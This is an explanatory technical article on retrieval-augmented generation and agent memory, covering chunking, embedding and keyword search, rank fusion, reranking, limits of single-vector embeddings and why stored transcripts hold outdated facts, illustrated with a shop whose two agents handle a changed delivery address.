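# Retrieval-augmented generation, its limits, and how to test memory that lasts and changes

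## What a language model keeps and what it must look up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model. Software searches a store of text for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes the answer. A language model is a program that continues text by computing from the words so far which are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. It works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

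RAG began as a way to answer factual questions from an encyclopedia. Developers now also use it to give a model access to its own past conversations and work, which they usually call memory. This is harder because a record of conversations keeps growing and parts of it go out of date, whereas an encyclopedia stays the same while a model consults it.

### Weights, window and store

Information can sit in three places: in the model's trained weights, in its context window, or in a store outside the model.

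The weights are numbers inside the model. During training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and software adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Nobody enters facts by hand. Anthropic's beginners' lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* treats factual recall as a side effect of learning to predict text. Researchers call knowledge stored in the weights parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters.

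A language model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, so its newest training data was at least two months old at release.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, has a cutoff of May 2026, so its weights contain nothing about the suspension. Anthropic therefore describes the episode briefly in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions it puts in front of chats with that model, and reminds the model that it has no other source for this information.

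Those instructions go into the context window, the text a model can take in during one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The instructions, every earlier message, any documents, and the reply all count toward the limit. Current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's estimate.

A small body of text fits in the window and needs no third place. A shop, for example, can paste its two-page returns policy into every call. But for the experiments in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, enough to fill roughly three thousand windows. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so a full window costs about $8 on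 every call, before any discount for text that the provider has cached. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

The third place is an external store, such as a folder of files, a database, or a searchable index of passages. Lewis and colleagues call it non-parametric memory, and they stress that people can read it and change it by editing the text. Software has to find a passage and copy it from the store into the window before the passage can affect an answer.

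### Why people began to retrieve text

A language model must look up events that happened after its training cutoff, such as a later election, and facts that never appear in training text, such as a company's internal price list or one customer's order history. Retrieval also gives the reader a source to check, because the software can show which passage it gave the model.

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues similarly argued that models relying on their weights alone cannot easily expand or revise their knowledge, give little insight into where a prediction came from, and may produce "hallucinations", which are fluent but false statements. To address these problems, they connected a text-generating model with 400 million weights to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and called the combination retrieval-augmented generation.

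One of their experiments tested whether changing the index changes the answers. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and built one index from a Wikipedia copy of each date. They then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. It named the 2016 leader 70% of the time with the 2016 index, and the 2018 leader 68% of the time with the 2018 index. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2018 index on 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2016 index on 2018 leaders. With only 82 posts, the difference between 70% and 68% is a question or two, but the drop to 12% and 4% is far too large to be chance. Replacing the index changed the answers without any retraining.

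The test was easy in one respect because each index came from a single date. No index held copies from different years that named different leaders as current. Lewis and colleagues updated the system's knowledge by replacing the whole store. A store that accumulates text over time is not replaced this way, so it can hold both the old answer and the new one.

In the same paper, the model gave the correct answer to real search questions 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained it. Sometimes a passage held a clue, and sometimes the model presumably had the fact stored in its weights. A correct answer in a test therefore does not prove that the search worked.

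### A model call keeps nothing

A program that uses a language model sends it text and gets text back. This exchange doesn't change the model's weights, and the next call starts from whatever text the program sends then. Engineers describe such a call as stateless, and OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* applies the word to every text generation request.

People who chat with these models rarely notice that the model keeps no record of the conversation, because the chat software resends the whole transcript with every message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a small example (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). The first request contains a two-word greeting and uses 12 input tokens. The model replies with a greeting. The user then asks for a description of language models, and the program sends all three messages together, using 30 input tokens.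 The developer can even insert replies that the model never wrote, since the model has no record to check them against.

When each call resends the whole conversation, the total number of tokens processed grows faster than the conversation does. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the hundredth call processes only about 20,000 tokens, but the hundred calls together process 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about a million.

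Providers have begun to store transcripts on their own machines so developers don't have to. Anthropic offers this in beta as message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI lets a developer keep a conversation under a permanent identifier or chain each new request to the previous response. Neither service puts the conversation into the model's weights. With chained requests, OpenAI bills all the earlier input on each call because that text still has to go through the model.

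### Sessions, agents and two kinds of store

A session is one continuous conversation or task. When it ends, the software clears the context window, so the next session starts without the transcript. If a session outgrows the window, many products have the model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary, which can lose details. To carry information from one session to another, software has to store it outside the model. In Anthropic's example for beginners, a user states a preference, the assistant saves a note, and two days later the product inserts that note at the top of a new conversation, so the assistant seems to remember.

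An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Typical actions include writing and running code or using websites (Anthropic, 2026). To call a tool, the model outputs the name of a function, such as one that looks up an order, and the function's inputs. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Each step is another stateless call to the model with a longer transcript.

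In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out that agents usually forget everything between tasks. The agent receives a task, calls its tools, answers or acts, and resets. They note that this helps with safety, since a designer has only one episode to reason about. Once stored information carries over, an error in it can affect actions weeks later, and checking the current prompt will not reveal the cause. Whether or not the agent resets, the effects of its actions last, so a parcel it sent yesterday may still be on its way today.

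The same search tools run over document collections and the records of past interactions that software stores between sessions, but the text comes from different sources. People write the documents, which the system only consults, while the system's own activity produces the records. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026) describes the corpus (the body of text to search) in classic RAG as "an input, never an output". The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction, while granting that the two technologies overlap a good deal. One of the four designs in the classification of *Agent Memory* (2026) is classical RAG with the agent's interaction history in place of the documents.

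That substitution changes what the store contains. When an editor corrects an encyclopedia article, the next copy no longer includes the old sentence. A transcript keeps both the old statement and the correction, and each was true when someone typed it.

### A shop with two agents

An online shop might have a returns policy that its staff write and revise, and two support agents built on a language model. One agent talks to customers and the other sends out orders.

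On Monday a customer orders a lamp and tells an agent to deliver it to 12 Mill Lane. On Thursday, in a new session, the customer says that the parcel should go to 8 Harbour Road because of a move. On Friday a second agent prepares the shipment. It took part in neither conversation, and its context window holds only its instructions and the order it has to send.

The returns policy is a small document collection, and ordinary RAG suits it. The addresses belong to the record of past interactions, and the second agent cannot reach either one unless some software saved it. If the shop saved both transcripts and made them searchable, a search for the customer's delivery address can return Monday's message as readily as Thursday's, since both are about the delivery address. Systems that write and revise their own memory try to deal with this, for instance by marking Monday's address as replaced.

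Researchers have worked on some parts of the problem much more than on others. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more effort on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, repairing it or letting it go. Somebody testing the shop's system has to cover all of it:

- Does it find the right text? A customer who wants to return an opened box needs the clause on opened goods, and the search has to bring up that clause from among all the others.
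- Does it keep what it learned? Thursday's address must still be somewhere on Friday, after the software has cleared Thursday's window.
- Does it drop what is outdated? Monday's address should stop counting as the current one, although the shop may want to keep it on file in case of a dispute. If the customer asks the shop to delete an address altogether, it should be gone from every copy.
- Does it act on what it holds? The second agent could give Harbour Road when a tester asks for the address, and still print a label for Mill Lane.
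- Do both agents see the same thing? The first agent may have saved the new address in its own notes, or saved it to a common store a minute after the second agent looked there.

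## Building a retrieval-augmented answer step by step

Suppose the shop's documents have grown from a two-page returns policy to several hundred pages of product manuals, shipping terms and warranty rules. A customer asks, "Can I send back a lamp if I've opened the box?" Sending every page with every question would be slow and expensive, so software has to find the few relevant paragraphs and give them to the reader, the language model that writes the answer.

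*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) divides the typical process into chunking, embedding, ranking and generation. The software prepares the documents once, in advance, then runs the search and the model for each question. Plain retrieval, which papers often call naive RAG, runs these steps in a fixed order over unaltered text. According to *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), it still competes with much more elaborate memory systems.

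### Splitting the text into chunks

The software first cuts the documents into chunks, short stretches of text that it indexes and retrieves as units. The simplest way is to cut at a fixed length, as Lewis and colleagues did for their Wikipedia passages. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) explains that a long chunk gives the reader more context but also more irrelevant text, while a short one is easier to match to a question but may not contain enough to answer it.

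Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested these choices end to end. They cut English Wikipedia in several ways, searched it with questions from Natural Questions (a collection of real search queries), and gave a small language model as many of the best chunks as fit in a fixed token budget. Cutting at sentence boundaries beat cutting at a fixed number of tokens. For budgets up to about 5,000 tokens, it also did as well as a more computationally demanding method that merges neighboring sentences on similar topics. They recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens.

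Many developers let consecutive chunks overlap, so that a sentence near a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable gain from this, and a 20% overlap means storing 1.25 times as many chunks. However, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, on Indian government regulations, an overlap of 32 tokens beat both no overlap and an overlap of 64 at every chunk size. With 256-token chunks, it raised the share of the evidence in the top five results from about 0.87 to 0.90. The studies used different documents and search methods, and one scored final answers while the other scored retrieved evidence. Either result may not hold for a new collection, so developers need to test overlap on their own documents.

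A chunk also loses its surrounding context. "This does not apply to items bought in a sale" is useless without the sentence before it. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) briefly describes one remedy, contextual retrieval, which adds information about the whole document to each chunk before indexing. Another remedy is to search short chunks but give the model the longer passage around each match.

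### Embeddings and nearest-neighbor search

A neural network called an encoder turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Developers train encoders on pairs of questions and matching passages so that texts with similar meanings, such as "send back" and "return", get similar lists even when they share no words. The length of the list, called the embedding's dimension, is typically between a few hundred and about 4,000.

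Each list is a vector, an arrow from the origin, and the usual way to compare a question's vector q with a chunk's vector d is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

If q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the numerator is 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0. Most current encoders output vectors of length 1, for which the formula reduces to the numerator, the inner product.

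The software embeds all the chunks in advance, so it only has to embed the question when one arrives. It then looks for the chunks most similar to the question, called its nearest neighbors. Comparing the question with every chunk gives an exact result and works well for a moderate store. Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, searched collections of up to 523,000 documents this way. Lewis and colleagues had 21 million passages, each embedded as 768 numbers, so an exact search would take about 16 billion multiplications per question. They instead used an approximate index, which links each vector to some of its neighbors so the search can follow the links toward the question. This search checks a small fraction of the vectors and occasionally misses a close match.

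Shorter embeddings save storage and time but reduce accuracy somewhat. In tests on the Indian regulations, cutting embeddings from 768 numbers to 256 lowered the share of evidence in the top five only from 0.886 to 0.863. At 64 numbers, it was 0.744.

### Keyword search

Embeddings handle paraphrase well but can miss rare words, such as a part number. The older method of matching words does the opposite. Its standard form is BM25, which in one common version scores a chunk d for a question q by adding up a term for each word t in the question:

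$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) counts how often the word occurs in the chunk, and IDF(t) is a weight that is large for rare words and small for common ones. Because of the fraction, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With k₁ = 0.9, the setting Chauhan and Agarwal used, a word that occurs once in a chunk of average length contributes 0.53 of its weight, and one that occurs ten times contributes 0.92. The ratio of the chunk's length |d| to the average length penalizes long chunks, which contain more words by chance, and b sets the strength of this penalty.

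Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding search with BM25. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a fact-checking task, BM25 did slightly better (75.1% against 74.5%). They suggest this may be because the claims were mostly about named people and things.

### Merging the two lists

Many systems run both searches and merge the results, which engineers call hybrid retrieval. The scores are hard to add, since a BM25 score has no upper limit and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each chunk's position in each list:

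$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum runs over the lists, and k is a constant, usually 60. A chunk that comes first in one list and fifth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318. A chunk that comes second in both scores 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323, so it ranks higher. With k = 60, the difference between first and second place is small, so agreement between the lists counts for more. With k = 0, the first chunk would rank higher, scoring 1.2 against 1.

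Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) reported in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* that reciprocal rank fusion consistently beat each of the rankings it combined. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that hybrid search with rank fusion beats either component alone on more than 85% of benchmarks. Chauhan and Agarwal got a less favorable result for rank fusion on seven standard collections. They compared it with embedding search alone, and with a weighted average that rescales both sets of scores to the same range and gives embeddings a weight of 0.7. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the first ten results.

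| Collection | BM25 | Embeddings | Rank fusion | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| Financial questions | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| Nutrition and medicine | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| Arguments | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 |
| Scientific citations | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| Covid-19 research | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
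| Duplicate questions | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 |

Rank fusion beat embeddings alone on only two of the seven collections, the ones where BM25 and embeddings were about equally good. On the other five, it gave the weaker list as much weight as the stronger one. The weighted average beat embeddings alone on all seven, but it ranked relevant documents lower than embeddings did on 8% to 21% of queries. Most of this harm came from the order of the results, since in every collection the merged top ten held on average at least as many relevant documents as the top ten from embeddings. Chauhan and Agarwal did not generate answers, so the effect on answer quality is unknown.

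Their September 2026 survey of product documentation found that two widely used search products, Elasticsearch and Azure AI Search, either recommend rank fusion or offer only that, while OpenSearch averages scores by default. Going by the table, a developer should first measure how much better one search performs than the other on the shop's own questions. If embeddings are clearly better, an average weighted toward them is the safer choice.

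### Reranking with a cross-encoder

An encoder processes the question and the chunk separately, so it cannot take the question into account when it summarizes the chunk. A cross-encoder processes the two together and outputs one relevance score. It can detect that a passage is about *unopened* boxes when the question is about opened ones. But it has to run again for every pair of question and chunk, which makes it too slow to search millions of chunks. Systems therefore use the faster searches to collect candidates and the cross-encoder to sort them.

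*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system with typical settings, built for a contest on answering questions over several turns of conversation. The system merges keyword and embedding results by rank fusion (with a constant of 10 instead of 60) and keeps the top 200. A cross-encoder then scores the first 100. The final ranking weights the cross-encoder's score at 0.85 and the earlier search score at 0.15, and the top ten passages go on to the next stage.

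A good reranker makes the choice of merging method less important. Chauhan and Agarwal gave a cross-encoder the top 30 candidates from each method. After reranking, the weighted average and embeddings alone differed by at most 0.011, except where the two searches were about equally strong. A shop with a reliable reranker might do without a keyword index. I would first test searches for order numbers and product codes, though, because a reranker can't rank a chunk that was never retrieved.

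### Ordering the passages and writing the answer

The software now writes a prompt from its instructions, the chosen chunks and the question. Chauhan and Agarwal cite several studies in which answer quality depended on where the relevant chunks appeared in the prompt. Most systems order the chunks by rank, as Bennani and Moslonka did. Some developers reverse the order so that the best chunk comes last, next to the question. Which works better depends on the model, and trying both on a set of test questions takes little effort.

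The instructions usually tell the model to use only the supplied text. Bennani and Moslonka instructed the model to answer only from the context and to reply "NONE" if the context was insufficient. To get citations, a developer numbers the passages and asks the model to put a passage number after each statement, and the software turns these numbers into links. The customer with the lamp can click through to the clause on opened goods.

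The model generates citation numbers the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a citation can be wrong. Software can easily catch a number that matches no passage, but a person or a second model has to compare the sentence with the cited passage to check that the passage supports it.

### The original model and today's practice

Lewis and colleagues built their system differently. They did not put all the passages in one prompt. Their generator took the question with one passage at a time, and they combined the results by probability. Write x for the question, z for a passage and y for an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The retriever gives each passage a probability p(z|x), which grows with the inner product of the two embeddings. In the per-sequence form, one passage has to account for the whole answer:

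$$p_{\text{seq}}(y|x)\approx\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z|x)\prod_{i}p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

In the per-token form, each token can draw on a different passage:

$$p_{\text{tok}}(y|x)\approx\prod_{i}\sum_{z\in\text{top-}k}p(z|x)\,p(y_i|x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The per-sequence and per-token methods differ only in the order of the sum and the product. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and there are two passages with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first passage gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second token 0.1, and the other passage does the reverse. The per-sequence method multiplies the token probabilities within each passage and then sums over the passages, so the answer gets 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.09. The per-token method sums over the passages for each token and then multiplies, so the answer gets (0.54 + 0.04) × (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.24. This is higher because each token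 can draw on the passage that supports it.

On Natural Questions, the per-sequence form answered 44.5% of questions correctly and the per-token form 44.1%. The per-token form did better at writing quiz-show clues, which often combine two facts. For a clue about Hemingway, the model relied on one passage when it began writing the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another when it began *The Sun Also Rises*.

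Lewis and colleagues also trained the retriever and the generator together. They gave the system questions with correct answers, without labeling which passages to retrieve, and adjusted both parts to make the correct answers more probable. This moved a question's embedding toward passages that helped answer it. They kept the passage embeddings fixed because updating the passage encoder would have meant re-embedding the collection repeatedly. When they froze the question encoder too, accuracy on Natural Questions was 41.2%, compared with 44.0% with joint training.

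Developers now usually combine a ready-made encoder with a ready-made language model, without training either on the other's results. Bennani and Moslonka's system is an example. Often they couldn't train the two together anyway, because the language model runs on another company's machines. The language model receives all the passages in one prompt and weighs them internally, so there are no longer explicit probabilities. This is simpler and lets developers replace either part at will. However, training no longer uses wrong answers to improve the search, so people have to work out which part failed.

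### How it goes wrong and how that shows

When an answer is wrong, the most useful record is a log of the exact passages that went into each prompt. If the right text is missing, the fault is in the chunks or the search. If it is there, the fault is in the model or in the irrelevant text around the passage.

Splitting a document into chunks can separate a rule from its exception. One chunk might end with "Customers may return opened goods within 14 days" and the next begin with "except light fittings, which must be sealed". If the search finds only the first chunk, the model will confidently answer that an opened lamp can be returned. The cited chunk supports this answer, so the mistake is hard to notice without opening the original document. Overlapping the chunks, cutting at natural boundaries and giving the model the surrounding text all help.

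**A near-miss passage.** The search returns a passage on the right topic that answers a different question, such as the rule for unopened boxes. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of iced tea and black tea, which are similar enough that a search for one can bring up people who like the other. The customer's old address is also a near miss, and a reranker may not push it down the list. Near misses become more common as a store grows. When S and colleagues mixed a million web passages into a collection of about 5,000 scientific abstracts, the share of relevant documents in the top ten dropped by roughly 20%.

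**Too few or too many passages.** Bennani and Moslonka varied the token budget from 500 to 10,000. The model replied "NONE" to about 30% of questions at 500 tokens and about 11% at 10,000, so a high rate of refusals is a sign of too little text. Exact matches with the reference answer peaked at around 2,500 tokens, and a score for closeness in meaning had dropped by 4% to 5% by 10,000. They tested only one small model from 2024 and warn that the turning point depends on the model, so 2,500 is a poor guide for current models. An answer that is right with five passages but wrong with fifty is a sign of too much text.

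**The model may ignore or misread the retrieved text.** It can answer from its weights even when the passage says something else. Lewis and colleagues gave their generator the opening words "The Sun" without any passages, and it completed the Hemingway title. The shop's model might quote the 30-day return period common on other websites when the policy gives 14 days. A tester can change the policy in a test copy to an odd number, such as 37 days, and see whether the answer follows. Testers can also paste the correct passage into the prompt by hand, and if the answer is still wrong, better search won't fix it.

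### The limit of one vector per text

Near misses come partly from compressing a whole text into one vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether single-vector search has a hard limit on what it can return.

A small example shows why embedding search might be unable to return some combinations of documents. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and four documents sit at the north, east, south and west points of a circle. A question is a direction from the center, and its two best matches are always next to each other on the circle. No question can return north and south together, or east and west, so the search can produce only four of the six possible pairs. If north and south are the right answers to a customer's question, no amount of training will help while the documents stay in these positions.

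Weller and colleagues proved a general version. Take n documents, and suppose that for every possible set of k of them, some question ranks those k above all the others. Require also that the lowest score inside the set beats the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then the dimension d must satisfy

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof counts how many question vectors fit in the space. Suppose two questions have different correct sets, so some document i belongs only to the first set and some document j only to the second. Document i must score at least 2γ above j for the first question, and j must score at least 2γ above i for the second. Since the vectors of i and j have length 1 and are at most 2 apart, the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart. So a ball of radius γ around each question vector overlaps no other, and all the balls fit inside a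 larger one of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows as the radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit. Each possible set needs its own ball, so the number of sets, n-choose-k, cannot exceed this limit.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

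Weller and colleagues then built a dataset, LIMIT, to see whether real encoders struggle. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Every question has exactly two right answers, drawn from only 46 of the profiles in nearly every possible pairing. The best encoders struggled to find even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results. On a version with only the 46 profiles, they still could not reliably put both right answers in the top 20. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given them and the 46 profiles in a single prompt.

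BM25 did well because the questions repeat the exact words of the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set's profiles with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles", BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the encoders.

### What the 2026 replies changed

Several groups replied in 2026, and most conclude that dimension does not explain the failure on LIMIT. S and colleagues cite an older theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate any set of k documents from the rest, however many documents there are. LIMIT has two right answers per question, so five dimensions would be enough. Wang, Yin and colleagues likewise found, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, that the minimum number of dimensions grows in proportion to k and does not depend on the size of the store.

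These results do not contradict the proof by Weller and colleagues, because the results allow the gap between right and wrong documents to be as small as you like. If the gap is tiny, rounding the numbers or rewording a document could reverse the order. But the proof doesn't explain why encoders fail on LIMIT. With γ = 0.1, it requires only three dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions were enough when they let a computer choose the vectors freely, and they write that the encoders' failure suggests other weaknesses.

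The large figures for big sets should also be read with care. Wang and colleagues calculate that, in a big store, the largest possible gap for sets of k is about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. The figure of 3,296 assumes a gap of 0.2, but the ceiling for sets of a thousand is about 0.03, so no embedding could reach 0.2, however long. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found that the dimension that achieves the best possible gap grows as k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises this dimension by only about 60%. They take this slow growth to explain why embeddings of about 1,000 numbers work on very large collections.

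If dimension isn't the problem, the encoders must be failing to produce the right vectors. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 datasets by keeping the document vectors fixed and using the answer key to calculate a good vector for each question. These vectors found over 95% of the relevant documents on nearly every dataset. Real encoders, which work from the wording of the question, rarely found more than 50%. Training helped them only on questions they had already seen. On a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, one encoder found 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions and 25% for new ones. Because the good question vectors were calculated from the answer key, the 95% result shows that the document vectors allow accurate retrieval, but it is little evidence that anyone could train an encoder to achieve it.

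Researchers still disagree about how much training can improve results on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar questions about other items, and it found at most 2.8% of the right profiles in its top ten. S and colleagues trained and tested an encoder on separate parts of LIMIT, and its score rose from about 1% to about 40%. However, the encoder then lost more than 40% of its performance on ordinary web search questions.

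Multi-vector models do much better. They keep a vector for every token, match each token of the question to the most similar token in the document, and add up the similarities. After training, such a model found 98% of the right profiles in the experiment by S and colleagues and lost only about 1% on web search. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections single vectors would have to be exponentially long while multi-vector embeddings stay manageable. Because 2k + 1 dimensions always suffice when each question has k right answers, those must be collections where a question has a huge number of right answers. Multi-vector search needs a larger index and scores documents more slowly.

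Most questions to a shop's help pages have only a handful of relevant passages, so the number of embedding dimensions is unlikely to matter for them. The profiles in LIMIT, which list what each person likes, are more like the notes an assistant keeps about its customers, and "Who asked for deliveries to Harbour Road?" is the kind of question in LIMIT. For such notes, the evidence favors running keyword search alongside embeddings and sorting the results with a reranker.

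## Why each query is answered on its own

After the shop's software has answered the question about the opened lamp, nothing in the system has changed. The documents, the index and the model's weights are as they were, and the next customer's question starts from the same place. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of systems in which an agent directs the search, describe the standard pipeline as two steps. Given a query q and a body of text C, a retriever R picks some passages, and a generator G writes the answer y from the query and those passages:

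$$y=G\big(q,\,R(q,C)\big)$$

The answer depends only on the query and the store, and computing it changes neither, a property called query independence. If forty customers write to the shop on Tuesday, the software can answer their questions in any order, and each customer gets the answer they would have got if no one else had written.

A query here means the question and everything the program sends with it, including earlier messages in the same conversation. Answers in one conversation therefore don't depend on other conversations, but they can depend on earlier messages in the same one.

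Some systems write to the store as they go. If C₀ is the starting store and U is the rule for updating it, then

$$y_t=G\big(q_t,\,R(q_t,C_{t-1})\big),\qquad C_t=U(C_{t-1},\,q_t,\,y_t)$$

In plain RAG, U returns the store unchanged. In a system that saves what customers write, the store depends on all earlier exchanges and their order. If the customer reports the move before asking where the lamp is going, the answer can be Harbour Road, but if they ask first, it has to be Mill Lane.

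### The shuffling test

A tester can check whether a system answers each query on its own by freezing the documents and running a day's conversations twice, first in their original order and then in a random order. The tester then compares the two answers to each query. If the system treats queries independently, the order makes no difference.

The answers still won't match word for word, because language models usually pick words with some randomness. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) used a web search to supply eight documents for each of 400 questions, and had a model answer every question twice from the same text. The two answers differed in wording about 75% of the time and in meaning, according to a model grader, 10.9% of the time. A shuffling test needs a similar baseline, so the tester should run the original order twice and count only the disagreement between orders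 that exceeds the disagreement between those two identical runs.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, shuffled the order of tasks given to agents that do write to a store. One method they tested, ReasoningBank, has a model write down lessons after each web-browsing task and retrieves the most relevant ones for later tasks. In the benchmark's usual order, the agent using ReasoningBank solved 1.5 percentage points more tasks than the same agent without memory, a gain small enough to be chance. In shuffled orders, it solved 4.5 points fewer. The usual order runs from easy tasks to hard ones, so the agent writes its first lessons on tasks it can do.

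Order can also change which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested three methods for learning from experience on the same five episodes in three orders, and a different method came first in each order. *EASE* (2026) reports a smaller effect for its own method, which solved between 54.2% and 57.5% of the same 120 simulated household tasks across six orders. The range is four tasks, and without repeated runs in one order it is hard to tell whether order caused any of it.

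### Static, stateless and unversioned

Critics of RAG often group together three properties that have different causes and remedies: a store that nobody updates, a pipeline that writes nothing back, and a search that returns old and new facts side by side. Logan (2026), in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calls RAG a "stateless lookup table" in which information persists indefinitely, retrieval only reads, and temporal continuity is missing. *CLAG* (2026) describes most standard RAG systems as read-only systems that work over a static index and treat queries as independent events.

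The store is static only by habit. The formula allows the shop's staff to change C every night and reindex, which need not mean rebuilding the index. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) indexed about 7,900 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 2,000 more documents to the same index and ran the queries again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results were still there, in exactly the same order relative to each other. Since about a fifth of the enlarged collection was new, losing a fifth of the old results is roughly what one would expect if the new documents were as relevant as the old. With keyword search, adding documents can also reorder the old ones, because BM25's word weights and average document length depend on the whole collection.

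The pipeline is stateless because of its design, and neither updating the documents nor heavy use changes that. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) describes the vectors in an index that has served ten thousand queries as "read, not learned from". To change this, a developer has to add a step that writes, and a later section covers such designs. Logan wants a strong version, in which every lookup makes the retrieved item easier to find next time and its competitors harder to find, as happens in human recall. Such a system would be designed to fail the shuffling test.

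The effect of missing version control depends on what the store holds. If staff overwrite the returns policy in place, there is only one version to find. But the system then can't correctly answer questions about earlier versions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains this problem for legal search, where a question about the law in 1999 gets today's law as its answer. Similarly, a customer who bought a lamp in March, before the shop changed its terms, gets the new terms. The shop can fix this by keeping both versions, recording the dates between which each applied, and filtering by the date the question concerns. This keeps query independence, because the filter is part of R and the dates are part of C.

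Dates on the text don't capture every change, though. The same paper points out that a binding court decision can change what a provision means without changing its wording. A shop has the same problem if a manager tells staff to stop enforcing the rule on sealed boxes and nobody edits the policy.

### Two addresses and one similarity score

When the shipping agent searches the saved transcripts on Friday, Monday's message matches about as well as Thursday's. The query can include the customer and the kind of fact needed, but not the street, which the agent is trying to find out. Small differences in wording therefore decide which message comes first. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) calls such questions value-agnostic and gives the example of a cyclist who has changed teams. A question that names a value could do worse, because "Is it still going to Mill Lane?" resembles Monday's message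 more than Thursday's.

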